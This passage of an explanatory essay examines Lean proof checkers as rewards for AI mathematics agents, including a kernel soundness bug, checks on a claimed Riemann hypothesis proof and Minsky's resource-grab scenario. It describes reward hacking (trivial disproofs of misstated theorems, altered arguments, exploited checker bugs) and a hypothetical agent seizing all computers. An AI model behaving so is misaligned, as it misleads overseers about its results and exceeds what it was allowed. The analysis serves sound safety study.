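Until a search succeeds, the agent receives only zero rewards, whether S is provable, disprovable or independent. An agent that searches only for a proof of S will never find out that S is false. If it also tries to prove the negation, as AlphaProof did, it can find this out, but it still cannot distinguish an independent statement from one whose proof it has not yet found.

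Lean's axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis, so an agent would never earn a reward for proving or refuting it in Lean. The designer could instead reward the agent for proving that the hypothesis is independent of ZFC. An agent could earn the full reward for that target, because Jesse Michael Han and Floris van Doorn published a Lean proof of it in 2020.

For some open problems, a program much simpler than a proof checker can check the answer. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has a separate checking program for each problem. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check this by comparing about 223,000 pairs of rows. In August 2026 a team of three people and Claude reported a solution. The program checks only matrices, so it could not have rewarded a proof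 that no such matrix exists.

Such checkers can also miss correct answers. Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. It removed another because it was no longer confident there was a counterexample small enough for the program to check.

### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an internal model. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%.

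OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more Lean code as it became available. So for many of the results, Lean checked a finished argument and was not a reward during the search. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether it had used Lean to train the model. The release is therefore good evidence of what AI systems can prove, but weak evidence of how much proof-checker rewards contributed.

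OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error. None of them had Lean code. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step, however convincing the surrounding text was.

### Buzzard's four questions

A paper may come with Lean code that does not prove the paper's main claim. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how to check for this in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. He recommends four questions, especially for code written by AI:

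1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement? Someone could change a definition or add an axiom deep in a large codebase.
4. Is the proof valid? The checker itself may have a bug.

To illustrate the first question, Buzzard gives a faulty Lean version of Fermat's last theorem that says, in effect, "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". It compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An agent rewarded for settling this version could earn the reward with a one-line disproof, much as one of the GPT models refuted a graph conjecture with a single vertex.

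An expert can spot that mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. In November 2026 a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thought the proof by Axiom's system was by far the strongest evidence that the statement was correct.

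This evidence has some force, because most accidental errors in a definition would probably make such a theorem false and therefore unprovable. It is weaker if the system that writes the definitions also earns a reward for the proof. The system could then benefit from an error that makes the theorem easier to prove, because the checker would still accept the proof.

About 290 OpenAI theorems came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. An automatic count of the files Lean accepted would include all 38.

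Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument to get it accepted. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's September result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and whose Lean proof, they say, does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem is true whichever argument Lean checked. But a mathematician who wants to adapt the written argument to another problem cannot rely on the Lean proof to show that argument is valid.

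Compiling a proof can be difficult too. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem. He declined to vouch for it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### How reliable is Lean?

Lean could accept a false statement because of a flaw in its logic or an error in its code. Its logic is based on type theory, whereas most mathematicians are used to set theory. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) offers them some reassurance by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed how to translate ZFC into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and a version of that theory back into ZFC with additional axioms asserting that inaccessible cardinals exist. A contradiction in the type theory would therefore give a contradiction in this stronger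 set theory, which few mathematicians expect.

Lean's axioms, like ZFC with a large cardinal axiom, prove that ZFC is consistent, so an agent could in principle earn a reward for proving in Lean that the 215-state machine runs forever.

Errors in a proof checker's code can cause it to accept invalid proofs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI, and Lean accepted it. The file exploited a missing check in the kernel, the part of Lean that verifies proofs. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers produced a fix within about an hour of this report. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), attributes the problem to a programming error, not a flaw in the underlying logic.

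The false proof had also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language, but only because Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a separate fix on 22 July had corrected another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

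Such bugs are especially dangerous when a checker's acceptance is used as a reward. A system that submits millions of files is more likely to find a strange file that exploits a missing check than a mathematician trying to prove a theorem, who is unlikely to write one. Training would then reinforce the exploit as it would a valid proof.

A designer can reduce this risk by requiring several checkers to accept the same file. If each of three checkers had an independent 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof, the chance that all three would accept it would be one in a million. But checkers can share bugs. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

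### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean, around seven times as many as Mathlib. He also tried to get Claude to write a readable version. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, these attempts came to over 250,000 pages, so he published only the code and a four-page note.

Buzzard's first question was easy to answer here because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). In that statement, every zero of the zeta function must have real part 1/2, apart from the negative even numbers and a special case at 1. The statement predates any proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

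The day after the release, a joint statement declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) takes Buzzard's questions in order:

1. **The statement.** Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined Mathlib's version.
2. **Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
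3. **The match.** Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.
4. **Validity.** Several checkers accepted the exported proof, including Lean's official kernel and others in different programming languages. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

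The checkers worked from the exported file, so malicious code in Alpöge's library could not have interfered with them.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof checker nanoda accepted the proof in just under 28 minutes using 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds using 64 threads. An older version of con-leche neither accepted nor rejected the proof because it could not process one type of definition in it.

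Not all these checks were independent of Claude. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026) points out that Claude wrote con-leche under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, and that Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. The agreement of nanoda and Lean's own kernel therefore matters, because an error shared by the proof and con-leche would be unlikely to appear in both of those checkers too.

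Sutherland also combined the proof with an earlier formal proof of a result by Guy Robin. In 1984 Robin had shown that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about ordinary whole numbers. For every n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than

e^γ × n × ln(ln n),

where e^γ is about 1.781. The number 5,040 itself breaks the rule, because its divisors add up to 19,344 and the formula gives about 19,237.

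Robin's result shows that, like Goldbach's conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis could have been disproved by a finite calculation with a single number if it had been false. If it had been true but independent of Lean's axioms, which nobody had ruled out before November, an agent trying to prove both the hypothesis and its negation would have searched forever.

The hypothesis is now a theorem, but Maier (2026) observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole proof. The code contains no comments. Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean accepts it is basically an appeal to authority, and is no substitute for mathematicians convincing themselves. Lean is a very good authority for someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true.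 A designer who wants an explanation needs a different reward, because the checker gives a proof the same score whether or not people can learn from it.

### Minsky's example and the compute used

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig repeat this warning in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Bostrom used a similar example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the AI in Bostrom's version converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing.

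The actual proof needed far less. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's account of the main advances, which runs from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing he used, as Grey Enlightenment (2026) complains in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis…*. His employer could supply it without taking over anyone else's computers.

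OpenAI said that its average October result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. This average excludes the problems that the model failed to solve. If the model used three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it used about 32 hours for each problem with a result, at a cost of roughly $1,000 to $11,000. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI obtained its best-known result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, by a different procedure, which probably used much more computing.

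These figures show that Minsky's program would not have needed the Earth's resources, but it might still have taken them. Minsky's concern was about an agent that can acquire more computing power and loses no reward for using it. Suppose such an agent gets a reward of 10 for a proof and has a 99% chance of finding one with the computers it has. If taking all the computers on Earth would raise this chance to 99.1%, its expected reward would rise by 0.01, so it would take them. A penalty of 0.02 for doing so would be enough to stop it. The systems of 2026 did not face this choice, because people decided how much computing power to give them.

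The agent would also not have known in advance that it could find a proof of the hypothesis. If the hypothesis had been independent, an agent with no penalty for computing would have had no reason to stop searching, and it could have taken every failure as a reason to get more computers.

An agent whose goal is to be certain of the answer might keep working even after a checker accepts its proof. It could build a second checker to guard against bugs in the first, then a third, with a smaller benefit each time. The designer can prevent this by giving a fixed reward once, as soon as a chosen set of checkers accepts the proof. This removes the agent's reason to continue, but also its reason to care whether the checkers were right.

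Eliezer Yudkowsky still considers the proof a warning sign. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, he argues that the methods behind it should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improvements to AI itself. Williams considers this possible but thinks the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A proof checker clearly accepts or rejects every attempted proof, and few other tasks have a test nearly as good.
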